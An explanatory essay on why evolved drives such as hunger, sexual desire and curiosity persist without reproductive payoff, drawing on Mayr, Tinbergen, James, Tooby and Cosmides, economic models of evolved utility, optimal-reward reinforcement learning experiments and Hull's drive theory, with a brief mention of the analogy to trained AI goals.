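# Evolved drives that persist without reproduction, and what they show about goals that outlast their purpose

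## What a drive is for and what the creature wants

A person who uses contraception because they never want children still gets hungry, feels sexual desire, hopes colleagues will notice their good work, and stays up too late to find out how a story ends. Evolutionary biologists explain hunger, sexual desire, status seeking and curiosity in broadly the same way: ancestors who had these drives left more descendants than those who had weaker ones or none. A drive, in this sense, is a mechanism that motivates a creature now, whatever the reason it evolved, so a person can have these drives without wanting descendants.

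Evolved drives that persist without reproduction look like goals that have outlived their purpose, and some writers on artificial intelligence use them as a model of how a trained system might fail to acquire the goal its makers trained it to have. Whether this description fits even the human case depends on whose purpose reproduction was, which is hard to settle.

The purpose of an evolved drive is genetic fitness, which measures how well a genotype (the gene variants a creature carries) spreads through descendants. Health and strength matter only to the extent that they help it spread. Researchers who study living populations usually count children, and the glossary of *Applying Evolutionary Anthropology* gives the number of offspring who survive to reproductive age as the usual stand-in for fitness. "Inclusive" fitness also counts a creature's effects on the reproduction of its relatives.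 As Tooby and Cosmides explain in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992), relatives are more likely to carry the same inherited feature because they share an ancestor. A feature that makes its bearer help a sister raise children can therefore spread even if the bearer has none. A childless uncle who feeds his nephews may be increasing his inclusive fitness, though his motive is probably concern for the nephews.

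### How a trait works and why it exists

The distinction biologists rely on here got its standard form from Ernst Mayr (1961), in *Cause and Effect in Biology*. Mayr, an evolutionary biologist at Harvard, asked why a warbler at his summer place in New Hampshire had started south on the night of 25 August, and gave four answers:

- The bird eats insects and would starve in New Hampshire in winter.
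- Its species' history has left it with a genetic constitution that responds to certain cues. The screech owl nesting next to it lacks that constitution and stays put.
- The shortening days had brought the bird into a state of readiness to migrate.
- A cold air mass with northerly winds passed over that day.

Mayr called the weather, the day length and the bird's physiological state proximate causes, and winter starvation and the inherited constitution ultimate causes. These explanations are all true together, and Mayr thought biologists had argued a good deal needlessly by treating such explanations as rivals. As an example, he cited the physiologist Jacques Loeb. Earlier writers had explained the growth of a tadpole's legs as an adaptation to life on land, and Loeb countered that feeding thyroid gland to even the youngest tadpole makes its legs grow. That finding identifies a trigger for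 leg growth but doesn't explain why frogs have legs.

Hunger also has both proximate and ultimate explanations. A proximate explanation of why someone eats too much might cite metabolism, cravings, the constant sight of food and social customs around eating, which are the factors listed in *The Exercise–Affect–Adherence Pathway*, a paper on why people do or don't keep up exercise. An ultimate explanation is that animals that looked for food when their reserves ran low were more likely to survive and breed than those that didn't.

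In 1963 Niko Tinbergen, who studied animal behaviour, expanded the scheme to four questions, two proximate and two evolutionary. The table follows the arrangement in *Tinbergen's four questions* (Nesse, 2018) and uses hunger as the example.

| Question | Kind of explanation | Asked about hunger |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Proximate | Which signals in the gut, blood and brain produce the feeling, and which end it? |
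| Ontogeny (development in the individual) | Proximate | How does a newborn's urge to suck turn into an adult's appetite at noon? |
| Phylogeny (evolutionary history) | Evolutionary | From which older feeding mechanisms, in which ancestors, does human hunger descend? |
| Adaptive significance | Evolutionary | How did differences in hunger affect survival and reproduction? |

Ben‐Dor and Barkai (2026), in *Through Time and Across Traits*, still describe the scheme as the standard analytical tool in evolutionary anthropology and behavioural ecology, though they want to extend the question about function.

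The word "ultimate" has caused trouble, and Nesse reports that its associations led Mayr himself to later recommend "evolutionary explanations" instead. In biology, "the ultimate explanation of hunger is reproduction" is a claim about ancestors, not about anyone's deepest wishes. But in philosophy an ultimate end is something a person wants for its own sake, so a reader with that sense in mind will take the sentence to mean that hungry people want, deep down, to reproduce. Mayr also insisted that a bird setting off on migration acts purposefully, because it runs an inherited program, whereas natural selection has no purpose.

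Laland, Sterelny and colleagues (2011) make another criticism of the distinction in *Cause and Effect in Biology Revisited*, arguing that causes often run in a circle. The peacock's tail evolves through the preferences of peahens, and those preferences evolve along with the tail, so a proximate fact about what peahens choose is also part of the evolutionary explanation. Similarly, when people began planting crops, their new diet favoured gene variants that help digest starch. Mayr had hoped to keep behaviour and development out of evolutionary explanations, but if Laland, Sterelny and colleagues are right, biologists cannot do so. This feedback still does not mean that an early farmer who liked bread was aiming at fitness, whatever effect his liking later had on his descendants' genes.

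### What the eater has in mind

William James made the psychological half of this point some seventy years before Mayr, in the chapter on instinct in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). He asks why people lie on soft beds rather than on the floor, and why they prefer mutton and champagne to ship's biscuit and ditch-water. James grants that science may well find most such habits useful, but says people do not follow them for that reason: "Not one man in a billion, when taking his dinner, ever thinks of utility." The man eats because the food tastes good and makes him want more, and James says he will probably laugh if a philosopher asks why he should want more of that taste.

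For the same reason, James objected to the phrase "instinct of self-preservation", which implies that the animal obeys an abstract idea it has almost certainly never formed. He borrowed a better description from the German writer G. H. Schneider, who divided the hamster's habit of storing corn into separate impulses. When the hamster sees a full ear of corn, it wants to strip it. When its cheek pouches are full, it wants to hurry home, and when it sees its store, it wants to empty the pouches. The hamster ends up with a stock of food without needing the idea of a future shortage at any step.

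Much of the later argument depends on what it means to represent an end. A creature represents an end when that end itself is the content of one of its beliefs, desires or plans. Behaving in ways that tend to bring the end about is not enough. As Schneider describes it, the hamster represents the corn and the burrow but not next month's hunger.

James recognized that memory can add foresight to impulse, which makes the human case more complicated. An insect that never sees her eggs hatch must always lay them blindly, he says, but a hen that has already raised a brood can hardly sit on her second nest without some expectation of chicks. Human adults know that food keeps them alive and that sex can lead to children, and they sometimes act on that knowledge. A convalescent with no appetite forces down soup, and a couple who hope to conceive consult a calendar. "One in a billion" is therefore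 a rhetorical exaggeration, but it is still true that people get hungry before they learn what food does for them, and would get hungry even if they never learned it.

### Executing adaptations

In a 1992 chapter, the anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides, who helped found evolutionary psychology, turned this idea into a rule for explaining behaviour. They define an adaptation as an inherited mechanism that selection built because it solved a problem affecting reproduction. A creature's behaviour results from these mechanisms and its present circumstances. Selection acted on past generations and cannot adjust the behaviour to suit a particular situation. Tooby and Cosmides therefore describe organisms as adaptation-executers rather than fitness-maximisers, meaning that organisms run the mechanisms they inherited and do not compute what would maximise their fitness.

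Tooby and Cosmides give the example of a woman named Susan who salts her eggs. Someone who treats fitness as the aim of individual behaviour will ask how this increases Susan's fitness. Tooby and Cosmides would ask whether an evolved preference for salt lies behind the act, since a habit may have no adaptation of its own. If there is such a preference, they would ask how it matched the body's need for salt and the chances of getting it in the Pleistocene, which ended a little under twelve thousand years ago.

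They accept that some evolved mechanisms work by pursuing goals, but they mean goals like "stay warm" or "protect your infant". They hold that no evolved mechanism has maximum fitness as a mentally represented goal. They also make a stronger claim, that such a goal is probably impossible to build into any computational system, and they cite other researchers who take a somewhat contrary view. The weaker claim can be true even if the stronger one is false. Under either claim, a person could still read some biology and resolve to have as many descendants as possible, but that would be the person's own idea rather than the working goal of an evolved mechanism.

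Executing adaptations and calculating fitness differ in substance, not just in wording. In the conditions under which a mechanism evolved, a creature that executes adaptations will do many of the same things as one that calculates its fitness, and biologists often predict behaviour well by pretending that animals do the calculation. But when conditions differ from those in which selection shaped the mechanism, which biologists call a mismatch, a creature that calculates its fitness would change its behaviour, while one that executes adaptations would carry on as before.

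Food is the familiar example. In a short essay, *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, writes that fifty thousand years ago human taste buds steered people towards sugar and fat, the scarcest of the foods they badly needed. Taste buds have not changed since, but calories in rich countries are now so plentiful that they do harm, and a scoop of ice cream holds more sugar, fat and salt than anything our ancestors could have found. According to the LessWrong Wiki entry *Adaptation executors*, if taste kept track of fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few micronutrients would start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful, which does not happen.

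Yudkowsky then distinguishes several things that people confuse when they ask what a taste bud is for. Its cause is a long line of ancestors who liked sugar, ate it and had children. Its shape is a molecular sensor connected to circuitry that makes the creature want more of whatever it has just eaten. Its consequence today may be excess weight and, he suggests, fewer children. He leaves the meaning of eating chocolate to the eater. Only the shape is in the taste bud itself. He compares the taste bud to a Phillips screwdriver, which will not reshape itself to fit a flat-head screw just because somebody made it to turn screws. He notes that the comparison is imperfect because taste buds evolved without a designer who pictured their use, as the screwdriver's designer pictured a screw.

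Some of his claims are too strong. He says that nobody who deliberately set out to spread their genes would ever eat a cookie unless they were starving. But one cookie would barely affect how many descendants they had, and eating it in the right company might even increase the number. He also links chocolate to weight gain, fewer dates and then fewer children, which is plausible, but he gives no figures. His argument doesn't depend on either claim. It depends only on the taste for sugar staying the same when the benefit of eating sugar changes, which most people can confirm from their own experience.

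### Ends, means and means that harden

Biology explains what causes a drive. To ask whether a drive has outlived its purpose, we also need words for the ways an agent can want something.

A final end is something an agent wants for its own sake. Someone who plays the piano alone, with no concert or exam to prepare for, may simply want to play.

An instrumental goal is something an agent wants because it believes this will bring about something else it wants. A commuter wants to catch the 8.15 train to get to work. If she hears that the office is shut, she stops wanting to catch it.

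A hardened goal is one that an agent first adopted as a means and now pursues for its own sake. Suppose a man takes up running because his doctor tells him it will lower his blood pressure. Ten years later he knows that a pill does this instead, but he still runs, even in the rain. Unlike the commuter's want, his desire to run survived the loss of the belief that supported it.

Real wants are often mixed, and the runner may still care about his heart as well. But his history, not how much he enjoys running now, distinguishes him from a man who simply likes running. He once wanted to run because he believed it would lower his blood pressure.

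Like the runner's love of running, the sexual desire of someone who uses contraception continues even though it no longer leads to the result that explains why it exists, and the person knows this. Across thousands of generations of a lineage, the desire looks like a means, since it exists because it led to children. But it was never a means for the individual. Adolescents don't start to feel sexual desire because they have concluded that sex would be a good way to get descendants, so they have no such belief to give up when they later use contraception.

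This raises the question of whose purpose is meant by "a goal that outlived its purpose." A hardened goal requires one agent who first wanted the thing as a means and later wanted it for itself. The individual never wanted it as a means. The lineage is not an agent with attitudes, and selection, if Mayr is right, has no purposes. Yet hunger and desire do seem to be for something. "What is hunger for?" has a good answer, and such drives fit the needs of survival and reproduction too closely for chance to be a plausible explanation. So a drive can, in some sense, fail to do what it is for while the creature gets exactly what it wants. It is unclear whether that sense is strong enough to justify saying that reproduction, an end the creature never represented, has lost its hold on the creature.

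## Why selection installs wants for food and sex and not a want for descendants

Hunger and sexual desire spread because they led to descendants, which raises the question of why selection didn't install a want for descendants alone. A creature with that want would eat only when eating helped it reproduce. Tooby and Cosmides thought that a want of that kind is probably impossible to build. Several economists have offered an explanation that works even if it is possible. On their account, a creature that wanted only descendants would usually have fewer of them than a rival that also liked eating and sex, because it would have to work out for itself which acts lead to descendants and would often be wrong.

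### Liking the act as well as the result

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, reduce the problem to one decision. An agent meets an option, such as a chance to eat, and accepts or rejects it. The agent succeeds, for instance by living long enough to reproduce, with probability p if it accepts and q if it rejects. Both probabilities change from one occasion to the next, since the food may be in the open or a rival may be guarding it. If they never changed, the agent could follow a fixed habit and would need no judgement.

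The agent cannot see p or q, so it estimates each from a signal, using the same rule for both. It then bases its choice on utility, the economist's number for how much an agent wants something. Success has a utility of 1, failure has a utility of 0, and accepting adds y whatever the outcome. An agent with y = 0 eats only because it expects eating to help it succeed, while an agent with a positive y also likes eating. Individuals inherit y, with occasional mutations, and the values of y that bring the most successes take over the population.

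Call the true gain from accepting D, so that D = p − q, and call the agent's estimate of that gain d. The agent accepts whenever y + d is above 0. To do best for its fitness, it should accept whenever D is above 0. Samuelson and Swinkels prove that the best y satisfies

E(D | d = −y) = 0

The left-hand side is the average true gain over the occasions when the agent's estimate is exactly −y. The agent is indifferent on those occasions, and a slightly larger y would make it accept without changing its other choices. If accepting helps on average in these cases, agents with a slightly larger y will succeed more often, and if it hurts, agents with a slightly smaller y will. At the best y, neither change helps. Each step only requires liking steak a little more or a little less, so ordinary mutations can reach the best y, provided that a higher estimate never goes with a lower average true gain,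 which the proof assumes.

Setting y to 0 gives an agent that wants only descendants. By the formula, this is best only if the true gain averages zero when the agent thinks the options are equally good. An agent that processes its information without error meets this condition. It will still make mistakes because its signals are noisy, but liking the act would not reduce them. An agent that processes its information imperfectly could also meet the condition if its errors happened to cancel out in those close cases. Samuelson and Swinkels show that this would be a coincidence, so for practically every such agent, some liking or aversion for the act does better than a want for descendants alone.

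Selection can adjust a liking much more easily than it can improve the agent's estimates by supplying knowledge. If people who like carrots slightly more have more surviving children, the liking spreads, however complicated the chemistry that connects carrots to children. An infant born with an understanding of vitamin A and its effects on reproduction would need a brain that mutation would be very unlikely to produce. Samuelson and Swinkels point out that basic grammar, of which people seem to have some inborn knowledge, fits in a couple of dozen pages, while a summary of nutrition would run to thousands.

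People can't learn the facts for themselves in time either. Nobody can learn by trial and error which nutrients lead to healthy births, and many generations of plenty don't rule out a famine next year. Samuelson and Swinkels cite an estimate that a random sexual encounter has about a 2 per cent chance of leading to a birth, and that chance varies with the partner's age and health. Making sexual urges somewhat stronger takes a far smaller genetic change than building in knowledge of those odds.

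### Better knowledge with an old drive

In one of their examples, p is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and the agent sees it exactly. The value of q is always 1/3, but the agent's signal about q is a random number between 0 and 1. The agent takes both signals at face value, so it compares the true p with a meaningless number. If it has no liking for the option, it accepts whenever p is larger than that number.

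This agent rejects too often. When the random number equals p, p averages 1/2 and q is 1/3, so accepting would raise the chance of success by 1/6. If the agent has a liking y, it is indifferent when the random number equals p + y. This can happen only if p lies between 0 and 1 − y, and over that range p averages (1 − y)/2. The best y makes this average equal to q, or 1/3, so y is 1/3.

Changing the rule for turning signals into estimates would not improve the decisions of an agent with y = 0. As long as higher signals give higher estimates, the agent will still accept exactly when the first signal exceeds the second. Under some rules, a small liking would bring no improvement, but each of these rules has this effect for only one value of q, so an agent that meets many kinds of situation will still do better with likings.

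Samuelson and Swinkels derive the best y but do not give success rates. The rates below are an original calculation from their assumptions. The calculation compares the ignorant agent with one that knows q exactly, each with and without the liking.

| Knowledge of q | Liking for the option (y) | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1/2 (0.500) |
| None | 1/3 | 85/162 (0.525) |
| Exact | 0 | 5/9 (0.556) |
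| Exact | 1/3 | 1/2 (0.500) |

- **No knowledge, no liking.** The agent accepts with probability p, so its chance of success is the average of p² + (1 − p)/3, which is 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2.
- **No knowledge, y = 1/3.** The agent accepts with probability p + 1/3, and always accepts once p is above 2/3. Accepting contributes 73/162 and rejecting 12/162, which makes 85/162.
- **Exact knowledge, no liking.** The agent accepts when p is above 1/3. Accepting contributes 4/9 and rejecting 1/9, and the total of 5/9 is the most that any agent could achieve here.
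- **Exact knowledge, y = 1/3.** The agent accepts whenever p + 1/3 is above 1/3, which is always. Its chance of success is therefore the average of p, which is 1/2.

Learning the true q raises success from 0.500 to 0.556 in an agent without the liking, but lowers it from 0.525 to 0.500 in an agent that has inherited the liking. The liking compensated for not knowing q, so once the agent knows q, the liking makes it accept too often. When p is 0.1, the informed agent knows that accepting will reduce its chance of success, but it accepts anyway because the act itself is worth 1/3 to it. Contraception is a real case in which knowledge improved and the drive stayed the same.

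For an agent that knows q, a liking of y (up to 1/3) reduces success by y²/2, so the informed agent does better than its ignorant ancestor only if its liking has dropped below about 0.25. If the better knowledge lasted for many generations, selection would push y towards zero and the loss would disappear, though this could take a very long time. Better knowledge can therefore lower the fitness of an agent with an inherited drive, but it might raise it if the drive were weaker or q were different.

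### Too few births to learn from

*The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior* (Robson, 2001) asks why a creature could not simply observe how many offspring each of its choices produces and repeat the choices that work. Arthur Robson, an economist who has written on the biology of preferences since the 1990s, answers that the creature would have too little evidence. He imagines it choosing repeatedly between two gambles with unknown odds. Each gamble yields food at some rate, and food yields offspring at some rate. A creature that likes food can compare the gambles after many meals, but one that counts offspring has only a handful of births to go on in its whole life and will sometimes settle on the worse gamble. Robson calls this a small sample problem. A built-in liking for food avoids it by drawing on the experience of many ancestors instead of one individual's.

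Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, give a small example. Option A produces two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3, and option B has these odds reversed. An individual born without a preference tries each option once and commits to whichever produced more, tossing a coin if they tie. It commits to A with probability 2/3. An individual born preferring A always picks A and has 5/3 offspring on average. Their figures imply that the individual without a preference averages 14/9 after committing. If this difference persisted for ten generations, the line born preferring A would be almost twice as large as the other, leaving aside the offspring born during the trials.

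Robson compares likings to the scores that the chess program Deep Blue gave to positions. The program could not search ahead to the end of the game, so it scored each position by the pieces left on the board and other features. Such scores could come from a statistical analysis of many complete games. Capturing a queen would deserve a high score because players who do it often go on to win, even though the capture itself doesn't win the game.

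A companion paper, *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (Robson, 2001), states the result more exactly. According to the paper, an individual whose utility comes from the expected rate of producing offspring can adapt quickly to any unknown odds, using a rule of thumb that requires no beliefs about probabilities. Conversely, any rule that is optimal for all possible odds must produce choices that fit this utility function. The creature in these models pays attention to food and doesn't need to think about offspring, but the effect of food on offspring still determines how strongly it wants each amount of food.

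*Biology and the Arguments of Utility* (Rayo and Robson, 2012) considers several alternatives, including a creature that has no wants and responds correctly to each situation by reflex. Such a creature would need no judgement, but it would need an immense list of responses, and people do draw inferences from what they see. Another alternative is an individual born with all the information that ancestral experience could supply, for whom wanting offspring alone would be enough. The paper rejects this as unrealistic because people are not born knowing, for instance, whether a partner's immune system is compatible with their own. That leaves inherited likings combined with the individual's own observations.

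In their simplest example, the individual must choose an amount x of something. Ancestral experience points to an amount s, the individual's own observations point to t, and the best choice is a weighted average, λs + (1 − λ)t. The weight λ is the share of the total precision that comes from ancestral experience. An individual will make that choice if its utility is

(offspring) − [λ/(1 − λ)] × (x − s)²

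so it wants offspring, but also dislikes straying from s. The more precise the ancestral information is relative to its own, the stronger the dislike. Rayo and Robson illustrate this with a hike across Baffin Island. Rivers are the greater danger overall, because a hiker has to cross so many of them, but hikers worry more about polar bears. There has seldom been a good reason to approach a large carnivore, whereas there are often good reasons to cross a river, and the hiker on the spot is in the best position to judge.

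These models do not easily explain why people have no built-in want for descendants. In the formula above, the individual still wants offspring, and in Samuelson and Swinkels the agent still values success at 1. Both papers explain why selection would add other wants to a want for descendants, but not why that want is missing. In Rayo and Robson, the want for offspring drops out completely only when ancestral information is infinitely more precise than the individual's own.

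Robson's argument about small samples suggests that a want for offspring would be of little use for learning. It could still help with planning, in a creature that understood where offspring come from. But Robson assumes that wants evolved before much intelligence did, and he notes that the brain's reward centres are evolutionarily ancient, while deliberate decision making depends on frontal lobes that expanded more recently. If that is right, hunger and sexual desire existed long before any animal could have formed the idea of a descendant. This seems the more plausible reason that selection didn't install a want for descendants, although it is a historical claim that none of the formulas establishes.

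### How strong a want should be

In Samuelson and Swinkels's model, the best liking for an act makes up for whatever part of its value the agent would otherwise overlook, and only close decisions count. They therefore deny that people like an act in proportion to what it adds to fitness. An agent that likes sex and knows that courtship leads to it needs no separate liking for courtship, however valuable courtship may be. Because people enjoy sex, Samuelson and Swinkels infer that people are better at working out how to get it than at calculating its benefits.

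The best strength for a liking also depends on how reliable the agent's own judgement is. Suppose that when the agent estimates a gain of d, the true gain is on average a + b × d, with a and b both positive. The best liking is then a/b. It should be stronger when b is smaller, because the agent's estimate is then a poorer guide to the true gain. Samuelson and Swinkels give blinking as an example. People can hold off blinking for only a few seconds, presumably because they have hardly ever had reliable information that not blinking would be a good idea.

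The same reasoning might explain why food is harder to resist when it is on the table. A hunter often has useful information about the dangers of today's hunt, but a person with a steak in front of them has less reliable information about whether they can safely skip a meal. In one of the paper's numerical examples, the best push towards accepting is 1/8 when the option is out of sight and 3/8 when it is in view. A liking of 1/8 produces the first, and adding a displeasure of 1/4 at leaving visible food uneaten produces the second. On this account, the discomfort of sitting next to a bowl of cashews would have been useful in ancestral conditions too, so it isn't only a product of mismatch.

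Korb and Brumley (2015), in *The Evolution of Utility, Or Why Is Sex Fun?*, accept the idea that likings compensate for poor prediction. But they reject a conclusion they attribute to the economists, that the strength of a liking is uncorrelated with the act's fitness value, because it doesn't follow. If creatures tended to underestimate both the benefits of good acts and the harm of bad ones, the likings that compensated would be positive for good acts and negative for bad ones, as common sense expects. They also propose that feelings evolved before prediction. A creature guided only by its feelings would have died out if it enjoyed harmful acts, so pleasure would have been correlated with fitness from the start.

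This criticism is logically sound but not quite fair to Samuelson and Swinkels. They say themselves that an act with a large expected value will tend to have a large utility, and they find it unsurprising that people have strong urges to eat certain foods and flee dangerous animals. The criticism applies better to a later version of the paper by Rayo and Robson. In its abstract, which Korb and Brumley quote, the preference for an outcome depends on how ignorant the individual is of its significance.

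Korb and Brumley also ran simulations in which agents on a 41 by 41 grid reproduced, passing on their liking for an act with small mutations. Over 30 runs, the correlation between liking and fitness averaged about 0.012 when the agents' predictions were fixed and too low, and about −0.013 when they were too high. Both correlations are tiny, though statistically different from zero. In a second set of runs, the agents started with predictions that were too low, and their likings evolved first. The average liking was 0.84 when prediction began to evolve later and 0.88 when it never did, so better prediction did little to remove a liking that was already there.

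In these simulations, p and q stayed constant throughout each run. Samuelson and Swinkels set this case aside as trivial, because selection then only has to reward the better act. The simulations therefore add little to the logical point.

They also complain that the economists' agents have no memory, which is more damaging to the worked example. An agent that remembered its past decisions would soon notice that its signal about q was worthless and could stop relying on it. Memory helps less with things that take more than one lifetime to learn, such as how a particular diet affects the number of healthy births.

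### Searching for the best reward

Computer scientists have come to the same problem from reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Reward here is just a number that the program receives at each step, and the theory of reinforcement learning does not care where the number comes from. In 2010 Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, asked which rewards a learning agent should have if the aim is to maximise its fitness. They define the optimal reward function as

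```
r*  =  arg max      E          E          { F(h) }
        r in R    e ~ P   h ~ <A(r), e>
```

Here A is a learning agent and R is the set of reward functions it might have. The environment e comes from a distribution P. The history h records everything that happens in the agent's lifetime as it learns in e under the reward function r, and F(h) is the fitness of that lifetime. The formula gives the r with the highest average fitness across environments and chance events in each lifetime.

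An outer search selects a reward function for how well it works across environments. This function is the agent's primary reward, which it has from birth. During its lifetime, the agent learns which situations predict primary reward, and these predictions act as secondary reward. They can reflect features of the agent's own surroundings that other agents' surroundings lack.

The set of reward functions, R, must include one tied directly to fitness, such as one that gives a reward only at each birth. By definition, the optimal reward function in R can't do worse than the fitness-based one. The experiments test whether it does better and show what it rewards.

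Their main experiment takes place on a 6 by 6 grid, which barriers divide into four rooms. Two boxes sit in two of the four corners, and their positions vary between environments but not within a lifetime. The agent can move, open a box and eat. A closed box contains food, but once the agent opens it, the agent has only one step to eat the food before it escapes. An open box closes with a probability of 0.1 at each step. Each meal adds one to the agent's fitness and satisfies its hunger for one step.

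Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions, each of which assigned a number between −1 and 1 to every combination of the agent's hunger and the state of the boxes, regardless of where the agent was. They report average results over 200 sampled environments. In one condition, food was available throughout a lifetime of 10,000 steps. In the other, a lifetime lasted 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first 10,000, so no agent could gain fitness during that time.

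In both conditions, the best reward function overall produced more fitness over the lifetime than the best one tied directly to eating. The overall best function rewarded eating strongly, but it also made opening boxes rewarding. When food was available throughout, a hungry agent received 0.1 or 0.2 when it had just opened a box and slightly negative rewards in its other hungry states. When no food was available in the first half of the lifetime, opening was rewarding only by comparison, because the hungry agent received −0.01 with a box half open and −0.05 otherwise.

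That small difference was enough to make the agent play with the boxes while they were empty. By the time food appeared, it had learned where the boxes were and how to reach and open them. The reward function tied to eating gave −0.01 in every hungry state, so during the first half the agent had no reason to prefer opening a box to doing anything else.

The agent with the best reward function ran back and forth between the boxes and ate from both, while the one rewarded only for eating mostly waited beside one box for it to close. Reward for opening helped only up to a point. With some reward functions, agents kept both boxes open even more of the time but ate less, because they didn't stop to take the food.

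The agent plays with empty boxes because its reward function makes it like opening them. Opening boxes is useful because food will appear later in the agent's life, and that fact shaped the search for the reward function. The agent doesn't represent that fact, since it has never encountered food and has no information that it will. It therefore isn't opening boxes in expectation of food, and its liking for opening them isn't a secondary reward learned from meals. Singh and colleagues think that exploration and play in real animals have a similar origin, and they cite experiments in which animals explored without having learned to associate exploring with food.

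A second experiment shows a larger effect. The agent hunts for a worm at the end of one of three corridors and can't see the worm until they are in the same square. Each time the agent eats a worm, a new one appears at the end of another corridor. With a reward for eating alone, the agent averaged about 1.1 worms in 10,000 steps, because its faulty model of the world predicted food where it had eaten before, and it got stuck. An agent that moved at random ate about 61. The best reward function gave a weight of 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to doing things the agent had not done recently, and that agent ate about 409. Its model was equally faulty, but the reward for novelty kept the agent moving.

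An earlier version of the work, *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009), produced something like thirst. Food and water were in different corners, and an agent's fitness was the number of steps on which it was not hungry. Drinking did not directly add to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one penalised thirst. The best penalty was small, at 0.04, and agents that were rewarded too much for quenching their thirst drank at the expense of eating.

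All of these agents have limitations, and the extra rewards compensate for them. Singh and colleagues accept that a simple reward for fitness would eventually be enough if an agent had a long enough life in an unchanging environment and a learning method guaranteed to find the best policy. This agrees with Samuelson and Swinkels, whom they cite, although the limitations differ. Samuelson and Swinkels' agent misjudges probabilities, while Singh and colleagues' agents have too little time or can't see where the food is.

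Other rewards that seem to serve no purpose may help for similar reasons. In *The pursuit of happiness*, Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022) gave agents a reward that depended on the task reward, the agents' prior expectations and comparisons with other standards. These agents learned faster than others but were less happy, as the model defined happiness.

### How far the simulations reach

In the boxes experiment, fitness is the number of meals. Singh and colleagues say they could equally have counted acts of procreation. But then the agent could have reproduced hundreds of times in its life, and Robson's problem of too few births would not have arisen. Because eating is fitness in this world, the best reward function also includes a direct reward for fitness. The experiment therefore supports the claim that selection can favour extra wants, but it does not explain why a want for descendants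 should be absent.

The simulation contains no population, inheritance or mutation. The researchers tested a long list of reward functions and kept the best, which shows that a reward for opening boxes would be an advantage but not that natural selection would find it. They also decided in advance that rewards could depend on hunger and on the state of the boxes, and used their experience with these environments to choose which numbers to try. They set the rate at which boxes close so that moving between the two boxes would be beneficial. For each reward function they used the best learning settings they could find, whereas a real animal's ability to learn has to evolve along with its wants.

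The numbers don't measure anything in an animal. A rat that explores an empty maze might have a built-in reward for novelty, as the foraging agent does, or it might explore for some other reason, and only experiments on rats can settle which.

Later researchers stopped searching for reward functions by hand. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019) describes a method that gradually adjusts the reward function according to how well agents do over whole lifetimes. *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (2025) comes closer to biology. Its simulated prey and predators gain energy by eating and lose it by moving, and their chance of reproducing depends on how much energy they have. Offspring inherit, with random mutations, the weights that determine what they find rewarding. Animals with useful rewards leave more offspring, so no one scores them for fitness.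 However, the researchers still choose which events a reward can attach to.

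## Hunger and curiosity when the biological payoff is removed

In 1943 the American psychologist Clark Hull proposed that all motivation comes from the body's needs, either directly or through learning. His theory, one of the most influential of its time, implies that neither a taste for sweet things nor curiosity could last long without a biological payoff.

In Hull's theory, an animal that has gone without food needs nourishment, and this need produces hunger, a drive that makes it search for food and eat. Eating reduces the drive, and the reduction is a primary reward that strengthens whatever the animal did just before. The textbook chapter *The Nature of Reinforcement & Its Effects On Acquisition* explains that Hull linked reward to the drive rather than the need because nutrients take a long time to reach the cells, and a reward that came so late could not strengthen the right habit.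 Thirst, sex and the avoidance of pain work the same way. Anything else that attracts the animal, such as the sound of a food tray, is a learned, secondary reward.

Hull also gave the theory a mathematical form. The strength of a habit after N rewards is

H = 1 − 10^(−iN)

where i is the animal's speed of learning. Hull measured it as 0.0305 in one experiment, and at that speed H is about 0.50 after ten rewards and 0.75 after twenty. The tendency to act is D × H, where D is the strength of the drive, so an animal without a drive does nothing, however strong its habits are. Hull thought that habits never weaken. When an action stops bringing a reward, an opposing inhibition builds up instead, which has to be subtracted from D × H. The animal then performs the action less and less, and psychologists call this fading extinction.

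If Hull was right, an animal should stop working for food that never nourishes it. It should also lose interest in exploring if exploration never leads to food, safety or another primary reward.

Everyday life is a poor test of these predictions. People who want no children still have to eat to work, travel or see friends, and knowledge helps with almost any plan. They would have good reason to eat and to find things out even if neither appealed to them in itself. The persistence of hunger and curiosity in people without children therefore doesn't show that these drives are independent of further goals. Better evidence comes from cases in which eating doesn't nourish and finding things out has no use. In the hunger cases, eating doesn't help an animal reproduce, because the food doesn't nourish it.

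### Eating that does not nourish

Between meals, the stomach releases more of the hormone ghrelin, which stimulates hunger-promoting neurons in the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain. Researchers can make a well-fed mouse eat by switching these neurons on. During a meal, the taste of food begins to quieten the hunger circuits. Food in the gut then triggers hormones that help end the meal, including cholecystokinin (CCK) and GLP-1.

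An ordinary meal provides taste, a full stomach and nutrients at once, so experimenters have separated them in several ways to find out which the animal is eating for.

| Procedure | Taste | Bulk in the stomach | Nutrients in the intestine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary meal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Drinking saccharin solution | Yes | Yes | No |
| Milk pumped into the stomach | No | Yes | Yes |
| Salt water pumped into the stomach | No | Yes | No |
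| Sham feeding (food drains out of the stomach) | Yes | No | No |
| Sham feeding with liquid food infused into the intestine | Yes | No | Yes |

In 1950 Sheffield and Roby taught hungry rats a response by rewarding them only with a drink sweetened with saccharin. Saccharin passes through the body chemically unchanged and provides no nourishment, so on Hull's theory it couldn't be a primary reward. It couldn't easily be a secondary reward either, because the rats had never tasted it. They might have liked it because it resembled sweet foods that had nourished them, but that liking should have faded as saccharin repeatedly failed to nourish them.

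Later experiments found no such fading. Rats that had saccharin on 165 successive days showed no decline in their preference for it. Saccharin solution contains water, which is itself a reward, so other experimenters used dry pellets of saccharin and kaolin, a kind of clay. After 250 trials, the rats were still running down an alley for the pellets and eating them.

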